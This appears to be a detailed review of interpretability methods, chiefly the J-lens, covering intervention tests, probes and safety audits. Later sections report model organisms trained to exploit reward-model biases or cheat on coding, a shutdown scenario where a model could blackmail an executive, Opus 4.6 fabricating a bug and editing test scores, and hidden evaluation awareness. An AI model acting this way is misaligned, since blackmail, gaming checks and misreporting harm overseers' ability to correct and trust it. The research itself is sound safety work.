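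To check whether the logit lens had failed because of a change in coordinates, Nadaf trained a tuned lens for each layer. It closed only one of 14 gaps, though the paper counts ten gaps in the main comparison. This tuned lens can only rescale and shift each coordinate, whereas Belrose and colleagues used a full matrix that can also mix coordinates. Nadaf's version can adjust only the diagonal of the matrix, and the matrix that undoes the 90-degree rotation in the four-item example has only zeros there, so the check rules out differences in scale but not a rotation.

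Nadaf also trained small nonlinear networks to find the answers in the hidden states. As a control, Nadaf trained identical networks on shuffled answers, and counted a case as a success only if the real network did better. The real networks succeeded in five of the ten cases. For first letters on the instruction-tuned Gemma, the network reached 91%, compared with 8% for the logit lens. Three of the five failures were in naming an object's colour. We can learn little from these three, because there are so few colours that the control networks already put the right one in their top ten at least 88% of the time, and the real networks could hardly do better.

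A further problem with the main comparison is that its lens readings come from runs without steering, in which the model may never have worked out the answer. Nadaf also applied the lens to some steered runs. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the lens's success with colours from 1% to 92%. On the base Llama, its success with capitals stayed below 8%, which Nadaf takes as evidence that steering works there through a route that the lens doesn't show.

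But at the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output. The readings appear to include that layer, since the peak for capitals without steering was at layer 32 of 32. If so, the expected token was rarely among the ten most likely next tokens even when steering worked. Part of the gap between the steering and lens results may come from the scoring, because steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens test counted only a particular token in the next position.

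The study does support the narrower conclusion, which Todd and colleagues had already reached on six tasks, that a vector can make a model perform a task even when the logit lens gives a meaningless list for it. An unreadable list therefore doesn't prove that a vector does nothing. The J-lens, which came out three months after the study, might make some of these vectors readable.

### Position, combination and component

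Better lenses may recover some of this information, but a readout of one hidden state can't show how the model produced that state. The readout depends only on the state itself, and different computations can produce the same state.

Nanda illustrates what is missing with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model combines the current token with "Michael" from the previous position. Feed-forward layers there then look up facts about him, such as "basketball" and "Chicago", and the model later retrieves the relevant one. A readout of "basketball" at "of" doesn't show which position the fact came from, which feed-forward layers supplied it or which attention heads moved it.

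Comparing readouts across layers and positions can suggest how information moved through the model. If "basketball" appears at "Jordan" in one layer and at "of" in a later one, attention may have moved it, but the model could also have computed it separately at each position. Distinguishing the two requires an experiment, as with the looped transformer Huginn.

A list of words also has no grammar. The hidden states after "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" could both give "dog", "cat" and "chase", without showing which animal did the chasing. The order of the readouts is more informative in arithmetic. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. This suggests the order of the steps, but not how the model added or multiplied. In the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda distinguishes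 methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the J-lens in the first group.

Researchers can recover some of the missing detail by reading each update separately and calculating how much each attention head and feed-forward layer contributed to "basketball". But the explanation then refers to heads and layers again, so readers need to know the architecture to understand it.

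## Do the words play the part in the computation that they suggest?

A readout alone can't confirm that the model is about to use "basketball", though most people who see the word there will assume it. Researchers have four kinds of test for whether the model uses it, and a lens can pass the easier ones but fail the harder ones.

### Agreement, recovery, substitution and removal

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the J-lens readouts of its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each test measures something different about this example.

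| Test | What counts as success | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | An earlier layer's readout already ranks "8" first | Whether the lens can show any step before the answer |
| Recovery | The readout ranks "spider" highly | Whether later layers use "spider" |
| Substitution | Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6" | Whether the model normally relies on this direction |
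| Removal | Removing "spider" spoils this answer but not unrelated ones | What else the answer depends on |

Agreement and recovery involve only observation. The tuned lens does best on agreement and the J-lens on recovery, but finding "spider" in a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it.

Substitution and removal change the hidden states during a run. Substitution shows that a direction can control the answer, but the model might hardly use that direction without the intervention. Removal is a better test of whether the model relies on a direction, but a negative result is hard to interpret because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, or the direction may capture only part of the concept. In Mamba-2, for example, steering the recurrent state along J-lens directions often changed the output, but removing the most prominent ones did not make any of the model's correct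 answers wrong.

### How the tuned lens was tested in 2023

In their 2023 paper, Belrose and colleagues had already intervened on hidden states to test whether the tuned lens depends on the same parts of them as the model does. They first searched a layer for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They removed a direction by replacing the hidden state's coordinate along it with its average value, and measured the change in the output with the KL divergence.

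They then removed the same directions in the model itself and ran the remaining layers. The directions with the largest effect on the lens's prediction also tended to have the largest effect on the model's. In a related test, they changed hidden states and checked whether the lens's prediction shifted in the same way as the model's.

These results are evidence against the worry that a trained lens picks up information the model ignores. But the directions weren't labeled with words, so the test couldn't show whether a particular word played the part in the computation that it suggested. A lens that skipped every intermediate step could also pass, because the test compared effects on the next token.

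Gurnee and colleagues later found that, on two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the word for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction for the same word.

### Swapping two coordinates

Most of the substitution experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* use the same operation on a source word and a target word, such as "spider" and "ant". It finds how much of each word's J-lens direction the hidden state contains, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

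If the two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the hidden state (3, 1, 5) becomes (1, 3, 5). The 5 stays the same because both directions are zero in the third coordinate.

Directions for related words usually aren't perpendicular, so a dot product with one would also count some of the other. The researchers therefore put the two directions side by side in a matrix V and use its pseudo-inverse V⁺:

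c = V⁺h, and h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c).

In the four-item vocabulary, h = (0.9, 0.5) is 0.23 cat + 0.83 dog. After the swap it is 0.83 cat + 0.23 dog, or (1.02, 0.14). The score of "cat" rises from 0.90 to 1.02 and the score of "dog" falls from 1.02 to 0.90.

In the simplest experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category and then name it. When the model had chosen "Soccer", swapping in "Rugby" at every token position made it answer "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, the researchers swapped in items that weren't among the model's ten most likely answers, and this moved them into the top five in 88% of trials.

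The two-step questions are more informative because the predicted answer is a different word from the one swapped in. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6". The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category, and counted a trial as a success only if the matching new answer came first. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

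A swap can also affect words that come before the swapped word. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The readout at the start of the second line already contained "fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light", changing the adjective before the rhyme to suit the new word.

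If a direction stands for a concept, the same swap should work for many questions. The researchers tested this by replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. They then tested swaps on 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

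The average combines very different results. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words never did. Swaps failed most often when the original hidden state aligned only weakly with the source word's direction. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its own direction for "three" may not match the J-lens direction for that word. Either way, the success with countries doesn't extend to every concept that has a vocabulary item.

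### Did the swap simply insert the answer?

The direction for "ant" might happen to contain some of the direction for "6". The swap would then change the answer directly, even if the model had not reasoned from an animal to its number of legs.

In his commentary, Nanda describes a more specific version of this alternative, in which the vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. Given a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could compute in parallel that the answer is French and that it is a capital, and add the two. Swapping "France" for another country would then change the answer even though the model did not take two steps in sequence.

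Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the intermediate concept works only because that swap contains a swap of the answer. If so, both kinds of swap should take effect in the same layers. They started each kind at different depths and found that, in Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the median case. Nanda finds this persuasive because the intermediate concept had much more influence than the answer in those earlier layers.

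The researchers also used their concept vectors, which they had made without the J-lens, from average hidden states. They swapped along the J-space part of each vector and, separately, along the much larger remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: replacement in top five | Two-step question: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
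| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held at their normal values | 0% | 6% |

All the edits in the naming experiment had the same size, so the gap between 59% and 5% can't be due to size. The remainder is a stricter control than a random direction because it comes from a vector for the same concept.

The 28% for two-step questions shows that the remainder has some effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the last row that nearly all of this effect passes through the J-space, because later layers compute the new concept and write it there. That is plausible, but holding the J-space coordinates at their normal values also keeps the original concept in place. The original concept may compete with the edit, which would lower the success rate even if part of the effect bypassed the J-space.

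### French answers, Spanish continuation

In their clearest test of which tasks use a word, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They then swapped that language's J-lens direction with another language's across the tokens of the question. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
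|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers in the first four rows followed the swap in essentially every trial, while continuation and foreign-sentence detection hardly changed. The readouts included the name of the language about equally often in every task. They were correct every time, but the word controlled the output in only some tasks, and there was no way to tell which ones from the readouts.

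The edit covered the question but not the passage, so the model could still have picked up Spanish from the passage when continuing it. But the model had the same information when it had to name the language, and its answer followed the edited direction. In the experiment with line lengths, the swap covered every position and still didn't move the line break.

### Removing the most active words

A substitution affects only one chosen concept, so to find out what the J-space does more generally, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position across a band of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Removing a direction sets the hidden state's component along it to zero, so removing (1, 0, 0) from (3, 1, 5) leaves (0, 1, 5). They left in place the directions for any words among the ten most likely next tokens in an undisturbed run, because removing those would have damaged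 the output directly. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

On two-step questions, accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero in the heavy version. On ordinary text, the model's next-token predictions changed much less at most positions. Where they changed, the new predictions were usually fluent but more generic. For instance, the model might lose track of the nationality of a botanist behind a species name. The researchers' figure includes a control with random directions for the medium version, but they don't mention it when discussing the results.

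They then tried fourteen tasks:

| Little or no loss, even in the heavy version | Well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Two-step questions |
| Finding an answer in a given text (SQuAD) | Trivia questions without options (TriviaQA) |
| Judging sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
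| Finding the odd one out | Summarising, translating and writing sonnets |

Performance on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. This fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results, since a model that writes them down relies less on the J-space to store them.

The rest of the pattern is harder to interpret. Translation and summarising aren't obviously multi-step reasoning, and the tasks the model could still do mostly ask for a choice or a short extract, which any kind of damage may affect less. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic", but suggest that not needing it could be the definition of an automatic task. It would then be true by definition that removing the J-space doesn't affect automatic tasks. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a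 given task will need the J-space.

In a separate experiment, the researchers added a concept's direction to the user's message and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The rate at which the model named the concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09 when they switched off the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that copy J-lens directions most strongly and faithfully from one position to another. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers didn't lower the rate. On ordinary text, switching off the copying heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

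Removal can also undo the effects of training. Gurnee and colleagues fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty and other principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. Even without interruptions, the model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, then dropped from 0.25 to 0.07 in a test where it had to report on a software bug that an agent had fabricated. Removing the directions of 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model at 0.25. The removal was less selective on a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive users. It raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

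### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Working from an advance draft of the paper, Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. They fitted the J-lens on 25 text sequences of 128 tokens, skipping the first four tokens of each. They had to write new test questions and say they didn't spend much time improving them.

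| Experiment | Result on Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both readouts and swaps |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Association | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
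| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda says this replicates the paper's core claims, and he finds the original evidence that models store intermediate concepts in a readable form overwhelming. The results in the table are more mixed than his summary. The result for two-step questions is the most troubling, because we would expect the same result if "France" worked only because it resembles "Paris". Nanda thinks the questions that Qwen could answer were too easy and contained too many pairs of this kind. He suggests that the poetry and arithmetic results may be due to a mistake by his team or a less capable model. He attributes the low association scores to each prompt allowing only one correct word, and relevant words did rank well in the examples he inspected. These explanations are reasonable, but nobody has tested them yet.

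After ambiguous sentences, Qwen's readouts show Chinese items for "what does this mean". The team also tested whether Qwen uses these items. Given the prompt "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," Qwen normally recognised the pun, but it praised the nutritional value of eggs when the researchers pushed hidden states away from the items' directions. Over several prompts with 50 responses each, this steering made Qwen less likely to recognise puns, rhymes and wordplay. But removing the directions, or steering at only one position, had little effect.

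Nanda has a general explanation for why edits are less reliable than readouts. An averaged Jacobian gives a noisy estimate of the model's own direction for a concept. The noise has little effect on which words rank highly. But removing a noisy direction removes only part of the concept, and pushing hard in the opposite direction to compensate adds more noise.

Nanda also has doubts about experiments in which the model writes a long response after the edit. In one, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that recognising the test had contributed to the model's good behaviour. But the edit may have worked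 mainly by stopping the model from writing these words. A model that hasn't written that a scenario is fake may continue as if it were real. Nanda expects some of the effect is genuine, but considers the result confounded. Experiments that measure only the next token don't have this problem.

Other tests on open models have also had mixed results. When Wang and Reid replaced a concept, the answer changed to match far more often on Qwen3.6-27B than on Pythia, a weaker model that often couldn't answer the original question. The effect seems to occur outside Anthropic's models, but its size depends heavily on the model and the questions.

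### Accurate probes that change nothing

The Spanish passages showed that a model can contain a readable word without using it for the task. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a quantity can be read very accurately from a direction, but changing that direction has almost no effect.

Researchers trained linear probes to predict a number from a hidden state. One probe predicted a named person's birth year from a layer of Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts. To test whether the model used the probe's direction for birth years, they took a prompt about someone born in, say, the 1920s and replaced the hidden state's component along that direction with the component from a prompt about someone born in the 1980s. If the model used the direction, its answer should have moved towards the 1980s.

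The other probes read a small transformer trained on artificial sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor of these sequences has to track how likely each state is. The researchers could calculate these probabilities exactly, so they knew the correct output after any edit.

They compared ordinary least-squares probes with ridge probes, which add a penalty λ on large weights, and chose the λ that worked best under intervention. As a reference, they also trained directions directly on the results of interventions, using distributed alignment search (DAS). Lower numbers are better in both error columns.

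| Model | Method | Error in reading | Error after intervention | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.004 | 0.002 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

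In both models, the most accurate probe performed worst under intervention. On Llama-2-7B, its error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention.

The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Suppose we describe hidden states by uncorrelated directions. With n examples, the probe's weight on a direction is

w = (covariance with the target) / (variance along the direction + λ/n),

where λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. Suppose the model uses a direction with variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, so w = 0.25. Another direction, which the model ignores, has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Its weight is 10. The probe's predictions still come mostly from the first direction, which varies far more, but the probe's own direction points almost entirely along the second. An edit along it therefore barely touches what the model uses. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become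 about 0.24 and 0.01, and the problem disappears.

Testing a probe on new data doesn't reliably detect this. It worked on Llama-2-7B, where the least-squares probe did much worse on people outside its training data. But in the small transformer, the least-squares probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new sequences, even though it had no effect under intervention.

The ridge probes were mostly faithful even though each was trained only to read, so the study isn't an argument against all probes. It also doesn't show that lenses have the same fault. The J-lens involves no regression on labelled examples, so it avoids this particular way of picking up unused directions. The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues propose for words of several tokens, is closer to the ridge probes. For each word, it takes the average hidden state just before the model would say that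 word, subtracts the overall average, and divides out the variance with a similar penalty. In one example, swapping its direction for "Tchaikovsky" with that for "Beethoven" changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

### Could the edits create the mechanism they seem to find?

An edited hidden state may be one the model never produces by itself. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues that such states can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. The model might then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

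Copying values from real runs, as in the experiment on birth years, can reduce the risk, but the combination can still be unnatural. A hidden state with the "ant" component from one run and everything else from a sentence about spinning webs may never occur in practice. A coordinate swap has the same weakness, and the double-strength swaps that raised successes from 76 to 101 go further from the original values.

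Removal experiments help show whether the model uses a pathway, because removing one it never uses shouldn't impair its normal answers. Removal also produces unusual states, so these experiments need control edits of the same size. In the best evidence, therefore, substitution gives the predicted answer, removal spoils the original one, and comparable edits along other directions do neither. The evidence for two-step questions on Sonnet 4.5 comes close to this standard, but nobody has tried to meet it for most of the individual readouts in the literature.

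### Is the effect true by definition?

The J-lens direction for a word is the average gradient of that word's score. Adding a small multiple ε of this direction v to a hidden state therefore raises the score, before the final normalisation, by about ε(v · v) on average, which is always positive. A critic can fairly object that we learn little from finding that the "Rugby" direction makes a model say "Rugby".

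When steered towards "Newton", Pythia and the Mamba models often answered "Newton" where the question called for "Isaac". The objection would also explain this, because a direction that only promotes its own word would produce such answers.

It doesn't explain why swapping in "ant" gives "6", because the gradient for "ant" was never calculated from the score of "6". It also doesn't explain another experiment on Sonnet 4.5, in which removing a word's direction made the model say the word more often. Gurnee and colleagues used sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. They chose 63 items on which the model normally did both tasks correctly.

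Removing the direction for "France" in late layers made the model less likely to say "France", both when it was supposed to name the country and when it was supposed to avoid naming it, as the definition suggests. Removing it in earlier layers, between about 38% and 54% of the way through the network, hardly affected the naming task, but the failure rate on the avoidance task rose about fivefold. An equally large edit to another concept of the same kind had a significantly smaller effect. The model apparently needed the early representation of "France" to avoid naming the country.

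Gurnee and colleagues also checked the J-lens with a method that doesn't use output gradients. Using concept vectors made from average differences between hidden states, they found each step of the sum in the same layers where the J-lens had shown it. Nanda considers this significant corroboration.

The objection weakens the comparison between the two parts of a concept vector. The researchers selected the J-space part for its alignment with directions that affect the output on average, so we'd expect it to have more influence than the remainder. But the definition doesn't guarantee that this influence produces the right answer to a question about a different word.

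### Do readers supply the meaning?

People find themes even in lists made from random vectors, as the 2022 study of feed-forward values showed. Substitution tests largely avoid this problem because the researcher specifies the source word, target word and expected answer before the run, so nobody has to judge whether a list looks sensible.

Most uses of a lens don't include such a test. Gurnee and colleagues say that readouts in the middle layers usually make sense, but they haven't measured how often. The unreadable ones could be noise, concepts that match no single item in the model's vocabulary, or something meaningful that people fail to recognise.

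A relevant word can also suggest the wrong role in the computation. When the researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python, "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens readout. A separate probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly changed, although it responded strongly to real Python. This suggests that the model had not mistaken the JavaScript for Python, though someone who saw only the readout might conclude that it had. In the opposite case, past-tense sentences raised the output of a tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the readout.

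## When is reading in words preferable to analysing the architecture?

The tense probe detected something that the J-lens readout missed, but someone first had to think of testing for tense and collect labelled sentences. A readout requires neither step, so it is attractive when nobody yet knows what to look for. The main alternatives take more preparation, but most of them can express things that a list of words can't.

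### What the alternatives do

Circuit analysis can use the same copying as the Eiffel Tower experiment, but it copies the output of one head or MLP at a time instead of a whole hidden state. Researchers measure how far each copied output moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris". Doing this for many components, and for the connections between them, gives a subgraph. The method requires no training, but the search takes many runs and usually covers one narrow kind of prompt. A finding about head 4 in layer 19 doesn't carry over to another model, because training gives the components different roles there, so the search has to start again.

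A sparse autoencoder, which learns its own directions instead of using the vocabulary, rewrites a hidden state as

h ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …,

where b is a constant and most of the coefficients f_i are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active directions, called features. The J-space decomposition has a similar form, but its directions come from W_U J. A learned feature can stand for a name that takes four tokens or for a point of grammar. But it has no label, so a person or another language model has to guess its meaning from the texts that activate it. Barez and colleagues list several known failures, including features that never activate, duplicates, features that split or absorb one another, and features that change when researchers retrain with a different random seed.

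Attribution graphs also show how features affect one another. To build one, researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to imitate what an MLP computes. They then calculate, for one prompt, how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. For the question about the animal that spins webs, the graph could connect a feature for spiders to one for the number eight, whereas a lens would only show both words. But the graph describes the substitute network, so researchers still have to test whether the connections hold in the original model.

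Other methods describe hidden states in sentences. Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into a second run of the model, with a prompt designed to make the model describe it. An activation oracle is a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about an inserted hidden state. A natural language autoencoder consists of one model that describes a hidden state in text and another that tries to rebuild the state from the description. Sentences can express relations that a list of words can't, such as who chased whom, but the language model writing them may fill gaps with plausible text.

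| Method | What researchers must train or fit | What it can express | Work for the next model | Typical check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Single vocabulary items | None | Changing hidden states |
| J-lens | One matrix per layer | Single vocabulary items | Fit again | Changing hidden states |
| Circuit analysis | Nothing | Components and connections | Search again | Removing or replacing components |
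| Sparse autoencoder | Usually one network per layer | Learned features without names | Train and label again | Reconstruction error, changing features |
| Attribution graph | Transcoders for the MLPs | Features and connections | Train and label again | Interventions on the original model |
| Patchscopes | Nothing | Sentences | Adapt the prompt | Hidden states with known content |
| Activation oracle | A fine-tuned copy of the model | Answers to any question | Train again | Known answers, comparison with the untrained copy |
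| Natural language autoencoder | Two language models | Sentences | Train again | Reconstruction error |

### What a J-lens costs

Fitting a J-lens takes one backward pass per hidden dimension per prompt, and each pass covers all layers at once, as *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a LessWrong post, explains. For a model with 5,000 dimensions, this gives

5,000 × 10 prompts = 50,000 backward passes
5,000 × 1,000 prompts = 5,000,000 backward passes.

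The logit lens needs no fitting, while Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to fit the J-lens. But Nanda writes in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that 10 prompts of 128 tokens seem to work well. Since so little fitting is needed, he would rather use the J-lens than the logit lens in practice. According to the reference code's documentation, as copied on CodeKK, about 100 prompts are usable.

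The code in *Anthropic's J-Lens* batches eight dimensions at a time, so the 1,024 dimensions of GPT-2 medium take 128 batches per prompt. The web tutorial *The Jacobian lens* took about 11 hours on a laptop to fit a model with 0.8 billion parameters on 100 prompts. Ten prompts would have taken a little over an hour.

Belrose and colleagues found that 250 training steps were enough for a tuned lens, which amounts to about 65 million tokens of text. The 50,000 backward passes above process 6.4 million tokens, and the five million process 640 million. A backward pass that doesn't update any weights takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, so the J-lens can take much less or much more computation than the tuned lens, depending mostly on the number of prompts. With 60 layers, the finished matrices contain 1.5 billion numbers, which take up about 3 GB at 16 bits each.

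Ready-made lenses, such as those on Hugging Face's *Jacobian Lens* page, avoid this drawback. Hugging Face's *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides lenses for one model at different stages of its training, fitted on 25 documents. The code that produced them reproduced a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.9984 across 12 concept words.

### Models trained to have hidden aims

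Safety auditors want to find aims that a model doesn't reveal in its answers. They test their methods on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports J-lens readouts from two of them.

One model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models prefer it. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 items, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word in the model with the hidden aim.

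The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts, including one for a function to check credit-card numbers, and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the top ten. They found the most of these words when they forced the answer to begin with "I", and almost none in the baseline.

They also applied the lens at earlier and later stages of the model's training. The words were already common after the model had read invented documents describing ways to cheat, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. Reinforcement learning made them more frequent, and later safety training reduced them without removing them. The early readings may therefore reflect a topic the model had recently learned about rather than an intention to cheat. The lens gave no signal at any stage on prompts unrelated to code, so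 an auditor who asked only general questions would have found nothing.

As with the whale backdoors, the researchers knew which words to count, but an auditor would have to notice "reward" in a list that also contains "assistant", "chat" and "prompt". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-lens can serve as a screening tool for misalignment introduced by training. Two successes with known aims make that plausible, but we can't infer from them how many unknown aims it would miss.

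### Readouts from ordinary models under audit

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to models that nobody had trained to misbehave. In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails about an executive's affair and his plan to shut the model down that day. The readouts contained "leverage" and "scandal" during the first emails, then "threat" and "survival", and just before the answer, "threatening", "assassination" and "murder". These words fit the situation, but the unedited model never attempted blackmail, so it would have been wrong to read them as a plan.

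"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt. Even after the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model refused in the large majority of responses, now because it considered blackmail wrong rather than because it had recognised a test. Recognising that the scenario was artificial therefore explains only part of its good behaviour.

The readout helped to explain a puzzling answer from Opus 4.5. An auditing program let the model search for recent interpretability research and returned invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported progress that it had made up. Readouts inside the search results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions or false information in material the model reads. Without the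 readout, an auditor might have concluded that the model was covering up bad news about its developer.

The audit of Opus 4.6 before its release provided four more cases. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" ranked highly in the readout at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" ranked highly before its text mentioned deception. In another, the model edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system, and the readout included "manipulation". The misconduct was already visible in both transcripts, but the readouts added information about when the model changed course and how it represented what it was doing. However, we can't tell from a handful of selected transcripts how often "fake" or "panic" also appears when a model does nothing wrong.

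### Can readouts predict unspoken evaluation awareness?

Developers usually measure whether a model recognises tests by having another language model search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, all published before the J-lens, report the rates of such remarks, which can mislead. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the models after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned them spontaneously in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

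To test whether hidden states reveal when a model believes it is being evaluated but doesn't say so, researchers need to know which prompts it took for evaluations. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to mark its answers to such prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose models add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about evaluations, and nearly all mentions of the sign, from the model's written reasoning but kept the sign in its answers.

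When a system prompt identified the model as one of the company's, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to 14.8% on WildChat, a collection of real user prompts. Telling the model that no evaluation was under way reduced the rate to below 1% on every dataset. The sign mainly correlates with whether a question looks like a test. It appeared in answers to 72.4% of the prompts that the original Qwen's reasoning had described as test-like, compared with 16.5% of the others. It was less common on prompts where the original model's reasoning had suggested that the user might be testing it than on other prompts.

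Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from hidden states recorded before the model wrote it. They compared ten linear probes, 22 J-lens readouts and an activation oracle, all built on the original Qwen, so they had no information about the sign's meaning. Each J-lens readout adds up the probability the lens gives to a set of words, usually relative to another set. One readout, recreated from Gurnee and colleagues, compares "fictional" and "simulation" with 100 everyday words such as "bicycle" and "kettle". Another compares a long list of evaluation words ("benchmark", "graded", "exam") with a list of deployment words ("customer", "production", "real").

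The table gives results at the last token before the model starts to reason, where the methods worked best. The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen run with the sign scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | J-lens: evaluation against deployment words | J-lens: "fictional" and "simulation" against everyday words | Best probe | Activation oracle |
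|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user prompts) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The best J-lens readout has the highest median, but it was chosen as the best of 22 readouts at the best of 11 positions, so its score is probably too high. The best probe's median is below 0.692, the 95th percentile for 12 neutral directions with layers selected in the same way. On WildChat, the J-lens's score fell to between 0.48 and 0.55 in the middle of the model's reasoning.

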